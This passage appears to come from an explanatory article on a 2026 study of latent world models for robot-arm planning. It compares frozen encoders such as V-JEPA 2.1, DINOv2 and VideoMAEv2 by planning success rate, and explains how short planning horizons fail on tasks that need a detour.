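Each success rate comes from 50 attempts in a simple simulated environment. Both studies changed only how the planner scored its goal, so the original latents must have contained enough information to solve nearly all the tasks. The same experiment could help diagnose a failure with a small object. If the planner succeeds with a different distance, the encoder had kept the object. If it still fails, the object may be missing from the latent, but the new distance or the predictor may also be the cause.

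*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) compared five encoders with different training losses on simulated robot-arm tasks. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 learned to predict latents of video, VideoMAEv2 learned to reconstruct the pixels of masked video, and VideoPrism learned to match video with text. DINOv2 learned from images by self-distillation, in which one network learns to match the output of another version of itself. The encoders stayed frozen while a separate predictor learned how the latents change with the robot's actions.

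Only V-JEPA 2.1, DINOv2 and VideoMAEv2 were compared in closed loop, where the planner controlled the robot and received a new image after each step. VideoMAEv2 had the lowest success rate whether the target was a distant goal image or an intermediate image 5 or 20 steps ahead. This is consistent with pixel reconstruction producing worse goal embeddings, but the encoders also differ in training data and feature format, and Alrasheed and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the training loss alone.

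They also replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome perfectly, and scored each plan by the true distances of the robot's hand and the objects from their target positions. When the planner looked five steps ahead, it succeeded in 92% of attempts with targets five steps away, but in only 41% with targets 20 steps away. The learned model with V-JEPA 2.1 nearly matched the simulator at 20 steps, succeeding in 40% of attempts, so better encoding would probably have made little difference at that distance.

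Alrasheed and colleagues explain that reaching a goal can require a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping an object. The cup example has the same difficulty even when the ball is well encoded. If the arm is already beside the cup and the ball is on the table, the squared latent distance to the goal is 3.87. Moving the arm away to fetch the ball raises the distance to 4.83 before the ball reaches the cup. A planner that predicts only a few steps ahead may account for the increase but not the later drop, and leave the arm where it is.
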